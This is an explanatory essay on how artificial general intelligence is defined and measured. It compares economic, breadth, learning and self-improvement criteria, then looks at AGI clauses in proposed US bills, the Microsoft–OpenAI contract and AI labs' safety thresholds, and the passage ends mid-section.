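Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, co-founders of the automation start-up Mechanize, argued in 2025 that most of AI's value will come from broad automation rather than research. Research is a small part of the economy, and people mostly pay for ordinary work such as selling, building, driving, teaching and caring. By contrast, people who expect self-improvement to change the world often assume that AI will have its largest effects through research.

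A hypothetical example shows why this could matter. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, and half of that growth comes from research. If AI doubles the pace of research, growth rises to 3%. To reach 10% through research alone, research would have to go at nine times its original pace. But if AI workers doubled the amount of every kind of work the economy could do within ten years, that alone would add about seven percentage points to annual growth, provided that machines, buildings and materials kept up.

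The argument supports criteria based on broad ability or broad effects, because an AI that automated only AI research would have produced little of the value people expect from AGI. Research may still be an important cause of that value. If automated research discovered the algorithms that made broad automation possible, nearly all the value would appear in economic statistics as coming from automation, even though the automation wouldn't have happened without the research.

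### A loop that nobody outside can see

Suppose an AI company hands all its research over to AI that improves every month, and releases nothing for a year. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for something similar, with algorithms improving ever faster while economic output doesn't grow ever faster. If the company dismissed 5,000 researchers and engineers, US employment would fall by less than it did in November 2026. Outsiders might notice large orders for chips and electricity, but every AI company places such orders.

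No definition that requires adoption would count this as AGI, however capable the system had become. Under METR's usage, the answer would depend on whether the AI could also do most other office work, which only the company would know.

Supporters of an impact-based definition can accept this result by saying that AGI hasn't arrived until it affects people, and they can follow Narayanan and Kapoor in watching for self-improvement separately. That is consistent, but it makes the definition useless to a government that wants to act before the release. When the company released its AI, the public would face a year or more of accelerated progress all at once. Cunningham and colleagues think the costs of adjusting to new technology probably rise with the speed of change, so this would be a bad time to start preparing.

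### A transformation without general intelligence

Electricity transformed society without being intelligent. The definition of transformative AI excludes it by requiring the technology to be AI. A growth threshold needs the same restriction, or any sufficiently profitable invention would qualify.

The restriction doesn't exclude narrow AI. If a program that could only design catalysts, the substances that speed up chemical reactions, made fuel and fertiliser so cheap that the world economy grew by 10% a year, it would be transformative AI and would pass the growth threshold. This is a strong objection to using the same threshold for AGI, but not to the idea of transformative AI, which doesn't require generality.

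OpenAI's charter handles the catalyst program better, because it excludes a program that outperforms people at only one kind of work, but it does so by requiring breadth, through the word "most". The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, so ten thousand separate programs that can each do only one job could qualify if together they outperformed people at most economically valuable work. For the "general" in AGI to describe an AI rather than a whole industry's products, the definition has to require that a single system be able to do most of the work.

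## What the label "narrow AGI" conceals

People sometimes use "narrow AGI" to mean a system that matches or exceeds experts in coding, mathematics and AI research but can't do most jobs. Taken literally, the phrase contradicts itself, because researchers adopted the word "general" to distinguish AGI from narrow AI. It also has no agreed definition, so the contradiction can cause confusion.

### Who uses the label

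Uses of the term "narrow AGI" are scattered. After OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, a participant in an online discussion proposed the term for a system at AGI level in coding and mathematics. The commenter didn't think o3 was quite there, but expected such a system to matter because these skills determine how fast AI research goes. The commenter thought it might even lead to superintelligence without full AGI coming first, with the missing abilities added later.

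The term "jagged AGI" has a clearer history. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, applied it in April 2025 to o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, Mollick calls them superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that it often takes an expert to find out where they can be trusted.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, applied the label again to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judged that Fable "almost" met this definition. In one test, he asked it to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next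 was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but did not correct any of them without being told.

Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issue. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business, which is what matters most to an owner.

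Mollick's "jagged AGI" is good at most things but has gaps, whereas a "narrow AGI" is excellent at a few things and may be poor at the rest. People could easily apply both labels to the same model, depending on which tasks they had tried.

Other variants include "minimum viable AGI", which the forum post *AGI is Here* proposed in February 2026 for an AI just general enough to count as AGI. In the same month, Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, used "AjoGI" for uneven expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks, judged by what the AI does rather than what it is. An earlier academic term, "specialized generalist AI", appears in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Each label qualifies "general", so its meaning depends on what "general" requires.

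### Breadth as a level

The best-known answer comes from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues grade AI on two separate scales. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them, performance is how an AI "compares to human-level performance for a given task", and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels of performance above "No AI":

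| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The generality scale has only two positions, narrow and general, so the scheme has no place for a "narrow AGI". AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". A general system's rating is the level it reaches across most tasks, and by that standard the chatbots of 2024 were only "Emerging AGI".

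It also conceals a system's strengths. An AI that is superhuman at 20 tasks out of 100 and emerging at the other 80 would be Emerging AGI, and so would one that is emerging at all 100, even though only the first might be able to prove famous theorems.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to treating generality as all or nothing. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they propose five grades of generality based on how many tasks an AI agent has mastered and how varied the tasks are. These grades indicate how narrow a system is, but they don't identify the tasks it can't do.

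### Breadth as ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test for this using ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

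| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, since much stronger models have appeared and the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only these two in August 2026. But the scoring method still limits the credit for mathematics to 10 points. GPT-5 already had all 10 in 2025, because the test covers only what a well-educated adult might know, up to calculus. An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score, so by this definition, a model that is already good at mathematics gets no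 closer to AGI by becoming superhuman at it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also keep self-improvement separate from their definition of AGI. They use "recursive AI" for a system that can carry out all AI research and development without people and create markedly better AI, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. One co-author, Eric Schmidt, named the San Francisco Consensus, in which self-improvement leads to AGI, but the definition of AGI he endorsed here doesn't mention self-improvement.

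One reason to test abilities separately is that developers can work around a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who tried such a model for an afternoon might not notice that it lacks lasting memory.

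### How an average hides a zero

GPT-5 got no points for storing memories, but a reader who saw only its total of 57 might think it was a bit more than halfway to human level and wouldn't know that it can't remember yesterday. An AI could score 90 with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage, or with nine points on every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the first case, which they compare to amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

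Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to solve the problem with a different kind of average. In an ordinary average, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The generalised mean lets the evaluator decide how far:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. Lower values of p penalise weaknesses more heavily, and as p approaches −∞ only the worst score counts.

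A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. He starts from a slightly different total for GPT-5, 58%, and gets a geometric mean of 16%. He then averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% depends heavily on the millionth. The table below applies the same formulas to the scores Hendrycks and colleagues published, first unchanged and then with memory storage raised from 0 to 30%, an improvement Fourati also simulates.

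| Kind of average | GPT-5 as scored | Memory storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean, zero counted as 1% | 39% | 54% |
| Geometric mean, zero counted as a millionth | 15% | 54% |
| Geometric mean, zero counted as zero | 0% | 54% |

Gaining some memory raises the ordinary average only slightly, but it raises the strict geometric mean from zero to more than half of AGI. Neither result seems right. A person with severe amnesia needs a great deal of help but can still hold a conversation and reason about a new problem, and we wouldn't say that such a person has no general intelligence. Fourati is right that an average can hide a disabling weakness, but a stricter average is also misleading. Readers need to see all ten scores to know what is missing.

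In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recommend against combining scores into a total. They also use ten faculties, but their list is different and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). Evaluators would give the same tests to AI and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report what percentage of people the AI beats in each faculty. They say that an AI that lags behind humans in any of the ten clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence.

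This standard is hard to meet if "lagging" means scoring below the median. About half of people are below the median in any one faculty, so if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (½¹⁰) would be above it in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but most people would still fall short somewhere. An AI that failed the test in one faculty might therefore be as general as most of the people it was compared with. The standard is also hard to apply because, according to Burnell and colleagues, good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

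### Learning instead of breadth

All these definitions are based on what an AI can do when tested. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objected in 2019 that good results show skill rather than intelligence. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argued that developers can produce skill with enough training data, even if the system has no general ability to reason. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones.

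Suppose two AIs prepare tax returns equally well and get the same score on an ordinary test, but one learned from 20 worked examples and the other from two million. When the tax law changes, the first needs perhaps 20 new examples, while the second may have to wait years for enough new returns to learn from. By Chollet's standard, an AI that got its coding skill from millions of automatically checked attempts could be extremely skilled without being very intelligent, and an AI with many gaps in its skills could be highly intelligent if it could fill each one quickly.

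In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, want to drop generality altogether. They argue that people aren't general either. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, and they seem general to themselves because they can't see their blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is weak compared with a computer.

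Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would have evaluators measure how fast it learns a new task, which they consider easier to assess than a list of everything an AI should already be able to do, because that list never stops growing.

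Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems will win, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers every mathematically possible problem, including an enormous number with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have much in common, so one system may learn many of them well. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have also replied that human brains can in principle learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that brains have limited time and memory, so in practice they handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

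Both sides can be right, because "general" rarely means "without limit". A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every disease. The more serious weakness of the new definition is the word "important", which leaves people to argue about which tasks count, just as they do about AGI. The definition also requires systems to exceed people, so it describes something closer to superintelligence.

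Adaptability improves on the list of abilities in that it distinguishes an AI that can't yet do legal work from one that couldn't learn to, whereas "narrow AGI" could mean either.

### What a listener can't tell

A hospital manager offered a "narrow AGI" will assume that it can do a wide range of hospital work. One such system might not retain what the nurses told it the night before. Another might retain everything but be unable to tell when it is guessing. The first would be tolerable for reading scans but dangerous for following a patient through a long illness, and the second might be dangerous for both. The word "AGI" gives the manager no reason to ask which ability is missing, and the word "narrow" doesn't identify it.

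"Narrow" can also make the system sound less consequential than it is, because a system can improve itself without broad abilities. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without any records of human games. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how it played itself millions of times and within days beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. That loop only improved its Go, whereas a loop in AI research produces better AI, which might then be useful for almost anything. An official who calls both loops "narrow" will probably prepare for neither, which would be a mistake in the case of AI research. Broad abilities may lag behind the algorithms, as Cunningham and colleagues' model allows, but the label is no evidence that they will.

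Adjective-noun labels such as "narrow AGI" and "jagged AGI" also sound like names for lasting types of system, though they may describe a brief stage. Mollick himself calls jagged AGI a "phase" and ends by wondering "how long it will last", a line that Downes (2026) singles out in a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. The best score on the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects rose from 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, to 41.3% by November. A designer who chose a new speciality in July because AI was bad at it might have had little time to benefit.

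Mollick has now used the same label for more than a year and a half, which is evidence on the other side. Jaggedness has lasted, but the gaps have changed. In 2025 he stressed unreliability, but by November 2026 he thought the problem was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and had more to do with taste and judgement. Anyone planning around the label should therefore check how old the list of gaps is.

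The label can also serve the interests of whoever applies it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe following. Hanna and Bender say the promise of AGI helps technology executives raise billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability. "Narrow AGI" would be even more convenient, because a company could stress "AGI" to investors and "narrow" to regulators without changing its description of the product.

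A motive doesn't make a claim false, and Hanna and Bender's argument can't show what any particular model can do, but it is a good reason to want someone else to judge the claim. Even careful frameworks only partly solve this problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises DeepMind's levels for making generality explicit, but notes that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and future changes to the levels all remain tied to DeepMind.

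People may also declare AGI early to play it down. Todd calls the claim that AGI already exists "rhetorically deflationary". Listeners may conclude that AGI is no great matter if this is what it looks like, and pay less attention to warnings about what comes next. *AGI is Here* was meant to do the opposite and make people pay attention. The claim could have either effect, depending on whether listeners have noticed any change in their own lives.

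### The case for the label

Still, the "narrow" in "narrow AGI" is useful because it makes clear that the system can't do everything, which people might otherwise assume when a company says it has built "AGI". Mollick is similarly careful, stating that even his definition of AGI leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs.

The label also addresses a gap in the vocabulary. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that landmark systems from the 1950s Perceptron to AlphaGo and AlphaFold were each trained for a particular purpose, while language models turned out to be useful for a vast range of things. Calling today's models "narrow AI" groups them with AlphaGo, which only plays Go, but calling them "AGI" ignores the ordinary work they still get wrong. DeepMind's scheme has the same problem, since a model that is superhuman in mathematics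 but weak at most other tasks must share a category either with AlphaGo or with the chatbots of 2024.

Todd's reason for drawing the line at human breadth is that an AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can do is more like an addition to the workforce. This distinction also helps explain why the cases in between are awkward. An AI that could do only AI research would be like adding thousands of researchers to an AI company, but everywhere else it would be a tool or no use at all.

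A commenter on *AGI is Here* argues that the term "AGI" only means something in contrast to narrow AI, so AGI "can't have exceptions". In the commenter's view, an AI that does three important things well is just a good narrow AI, and calling it AGI adds no information. Hassabis holds a milder view. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board" on cognitive tasks.

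The commenter's rule is too strict, since a person who is blind or very bad at arithmetic is still generally intelligent. But the commenter is right that the label gives too little information. AI Futures Project's term "superhuman AI researcher", for an AI that can fully automate AI research, describes what the system does without implying anything about its other abilities. For a system with a few gaps, "good at most office work but can't remember last week" is clumsier than "jagged AGI" but far more useful. The label is acceptable only as shorthand among people who already know what the system can and can't do.

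### Four imagined systems

Four imagined systems help to show how much depends on the choice of criterion:

- **The pure AI researcher** outperforms the best human teams at building AI, and its company uses it to make ever better AI researchers. Neither it nor its successors can do any other job, and the company has released nothing.
- **The broad worker** does nearly every office job as well as a skilled employee, including ordinary programming, but is useless at original research. It went on sale yesterday.
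- **The cheap assistant** is somewhat worse than an average employee at most office tasks. It costs so little that every firm uses it, and the world economy is growing by 10% a year as a result.
- **The locked-away system** is far better than the best people at nearly everything. Its developer tested it, switched it off and has never used it, even for research.

| System | Coding and mathematics | Self-improvement | Breadth | Impact |
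|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure AI researcher | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Broad worker | No | No | Yes, by most definitions | Not yet |
| Cheap assistant | No | No | No | Yes, by the growth threshold |
| Locked-away system | Yes | Able to, but no loop is running | Yes | No |

Each system passes between one and three of the four tests. The coding and self-improvement criteria give the most similar results, as one would expect if people value coding mainly because it helps to build AI. Their results differ only for the locked-away system, and they match there too if self-improvement means an ability rather than a process under way.

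The impact criterion often conflicts with the criteria based on ability. Coding and breadth each give the opposite result to it on three of the four systems. The cheap assistant is the least capable of the four but the only one that has changed the world. Something like it may also be closer to existing than the others are. Mollick (2026) argued in *The Overhang* in September that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were already enough for "transformative impact in large sections of the economy", and that human institutions were too slow to keep up. But the cheap assistant wouldn't meet the charter's definition, because it doesn't outperform people. Even Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five grades of generality would give little warning of its effects. They note that a technology transforms society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

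People who define AGI by breadth would disagree about the broad worker. It would probably pass Hendrycks and colleagues' test, since original research isn't one of their ten abilities. Under Chollet's approach, whether it counts as AGI depends on why it can't do research. If it could learn to do research as quickly as a person, the gap would hardly matter, but if no amount of teaching helped, it would lack a skill that people can acquire. Goldfeder and colleagues would surely count research as important, so they would disqualify a worker that could never do it.

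DeepMind's levels rank the locked-away system at the top, as a superhuman AGI, because they are partly based on the principle of judging an AI's potential rather than its deployment. The same system doesn't meet the growth threshold or the definition of transformative AI. Mollick's two accounts of jagged AGI also differ on whether it qualifies. In 2025 he required real changes to how people work and live, which a switched-off system could not produce, but his 2026 definition of AGI requires only ability.

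Of the four, only the pure AI researcher is a "narrow AGI" in the usual sense, and it may be the hardest to build exactly as described. A good AI researcher reads papers, writes clearly, plans months of work and notices when a result looks wrong. These skills are useful in many other jobs, so a real system would probably be broader than the imagined one. It could also gain breadth indirectly, by building other AIs. Suppose it could do no legal work itself but could build a competent legal AI in a week and a medical one the week after. If evaluators judged the AI researcher and everything it builds as one system, and measured how fast that system took on new tasks, they might have to call it highly adaptable.

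## Criteria in laws, contracts and safety rules

Laws, contracts and company safety rules have to settle what counts as AGI, who decides and what happens next. People who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing about whether it has arrived, but a court needs an answer if it has to decide whether an engineer goes to prison, and so does a company that owes its partner a share of its revenue until AGI arrives.

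### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the full bill on September 23. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get the department's approval before releasing them. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

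The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could easily be modified to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

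Roll Call and Cappelletti both described the bill's target as AI that exceeds human cognition, but the bill's summary says "match or exceed". AI that only matches people across many fields is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. The summary also doesn't specify which people AI would be compared with. If the standard is an average adult, a prosecutor could argue that companies already sell superintelligence, since Mollick thought Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer.

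The wording about easy modification is better chosen. Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when OpenAI's tools preserved its reasoning. A legal test based only on the weaker setup would have missed some of that ability.

The act would also ban many systems that aren't superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the act's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The act lists six, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including for a company's internal use. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, hacking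 into computers, and modifying the system's own functions. The act would therefore ban systems that can automate AI research because they could lead to superintelligence, without defining them as superintelligent.

The act would ban three of the four imagined systems in the previous section. It would ban the pure AI researcher for its precursor trait, the broad worker for matching human abilities, and the locked-away system because possession alone is enough to break the act. The cheap assistant, the only one that has transformed the economy, is the most likely to stay legal.

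An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, combined several traits instead. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a programme to assess systems that can operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. If a system needs all of these traits to qualify, one that can only do AI research would not be covered. Requiring several traits makes officials less likely to pursue harmless software, but it also lets a company avoid the rule by leaving out one trait.

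The Sanders and Casar ban covers development as well as release, which should make it apply early enough, but developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A company that tested its new model and found that it could automate AI research would already have developed a banned system and would possess it. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so whether the company faced them would depend largely on how clearly it could have foreseen the result.

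### Whether the ban covers today's AI

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now. It quotes the sponsors' statement in a September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, those models have the first precursor trait. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether the twofold speedup METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way.

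The argument is weaker than it looks because automating the process of AI research could mean doing all of it or only some of it. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research work in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously, so it had only partly automated the process. A press release also isn't the text of a law. But a bill that leaves such a basic question open is a poor basis for criminal charges, and the meaning of "greatly accelerate" is open to argument too.

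Before Reason made this criticism, Casar came closest to answering it when he said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. That may reassure a hospital that uses a program to read scans, but it doesn't settle how the bill would treat Claude or GPT-6. Supporters could answer more bluntly that the bill is meant to stop the most advanced systems. Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced" if their leaders admit they are losing control.

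This justifies the pause better than it justifies the ban on precursors. During a pause, a company could presumably keep running the model it already has, but if that model has a precursor trait, the ban prohibits the company from even keeping a copy.

Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He still wants one and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, may be necessary. But *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) opposes a permanent, unilateral US ban. A permanent ban also needs a more precise criterion than a pause does, because changing it would take a new act of Congress, while officials can revise a pause's criterion when it comes up for renewal.

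### Casar's narrower ban

In early November, the day after METR published its estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. He later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger act. But that act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once, according to Reason, and never defines it.

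The skinny bill would need to define self-improvement, and the usual definitions would produce very different laws. If any feedback loop counts, the ban would cover the coding assistants that every AI company uses. If the term means AI that builds its successor without people, a company could comply by having one employee sign off on each plan. A ban on self-sustaining acceleration would require officials to work out how fast AI would have progressed with the same staff and chips but without AI's help, and only the company has the data for that.

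A more workable ban might cover specific conduct. Congress could, for example, prohibit companies from letting AI start a large training run, or change the code that trains its successor, without a person's approval. Training runs use a lot of electricity and leave records that inspectors can check. The law would still have to define what counts as approval, since an employee who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each.

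### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were set to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, public accounts indicate that OpenAI, an interested party, would make the initial decision about whether it had achieved AGI.

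The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is hard to enforce in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make it more concrete. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the companies' unpublished 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion.

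The $100 billion profit threshold is much less precise than it sounds because it depends on a system's ability to earn that amount. A system can have this ability before it has earned anything, so someone would have to forecast its profits, and OpenAI and Microsoft had good reason to forecast differently. Counting only actual profits would be easier, but OpenAI could then delay reaching the threshold by spending more on chips, and a program that only sold advertising could count as AGI if it made enough profit.

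Fletcher and Khan ask how an AI could "generate" a profit at all. If ordinary income from AI products counts, they argue, the clause mostly measures how long Microsoft can benefit from OpenAI's work. They estimate that period at perhaps ten years, based on revenue from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

In October 2025 the companies changed the judge. Under the terms in Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but "an independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the result:

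- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of OpenAI's programming interface on Microsoft's cloud service, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

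The announcement gave a panel the job of verifying AGI but didn't publish the test the panel would apply. It also left the timing to OpenAI, since the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it early. The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so if OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, each year without AGI would add $10 billion to what it owed. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but nobody could make OpenAI declare an AGI it preferred to keep quiet. Fletcher and Khan warn that a contractual threshold may reward delay, vagueness about what a system can do, and gradual changes to the definition.

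One part of the October agreement used computing power as a criterion. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before a declaration that AGI had been reached, its models would be subject to computing thresholds, which the companies set far above the size of systems then used to train leading models. Computing power is a crude guide to intelligence, but it is easier to measure, so two companies can agree on how much of it a training run used.

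Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later, they announced terms that made both much less important. Microsoft (2026) lists a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and payments from OpenAI that continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Willison reasonably concludes that the AGI clause is dead, though the published terms don't include a reason for the change or specify whether the expert panel still has a role.

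When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September, little in the contract's published terms depended on whether he was right. Dates and a payment cap had replaced "AGI", the most disputed word in the contract. An accountant can apply those terms without assessing a system's intelligence.

### The laboratories' own thresholds

AI companies also have safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger precautions when a model reaches certain abilities. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all had thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. None of these thresholds depended on calling a model AGI.

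| Company | One threshold in 2025 | Another threshold in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI brings about two years' worth of progress in one, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| OpenAI | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by new model generations arriving in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |
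| Google DeepMind | People have used AI to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost |

The thresholds in the middle column mostly led to tighter security to keep outsiders from stealing the model. Anthropic also promised to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. OpenAI went furthest, saying it would halt further development at its full-automation threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments, which matters because a model that does AI research can have large effects before anyone outside the company uses it.

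Some of these thresholds can be detected sooner than others. Suppose a new generation of models took 20 weeks to build in 2024 and takes four weeks now. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that this pace was holding, it would meanwhile build about three more generations, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. The framework called this sustained speedup a lagging indicator and paired it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent, which evaluators could in principle detect earlier.

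The choice of baseline also matters. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup is relative to the pace of progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's 2025 threshold of two years' progress in one used the pace from 2018 to 2024 and measured progress in effective compute. A company could therefore show a twofold speedup by only one of these measures.

The company is the judge in each case. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision with advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons when it changes the framework. Anthropic's more recent policy adds risk reports and a public record of changes, and aims for independent outside review, but the company still certifies its own models. Casar says that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any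 other industry".

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Such an agreement would go further than separate company rules. It would require a scale that extends well above human ability, and the laboratories would have to invent most of that scale first.

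### Separately named milestones

The safety frameworks don't use the word "AGI", and Toner thinks nobody else should either. In her view, the term was useful when it referred to something far away. Today's AI meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others', so the word no longer makes clear what a speaker means.

Toner finds that people mostly use "AGI" for two purposes. One is to say that AI still has a long way to go, and for this she suggests simply saying so, or using "superintelligence", which she considers distant enough to be a helpful direction. The other is to predict that everything will change after a certain point. People who mean this should name the point and explain why it matters. She offers four examples:

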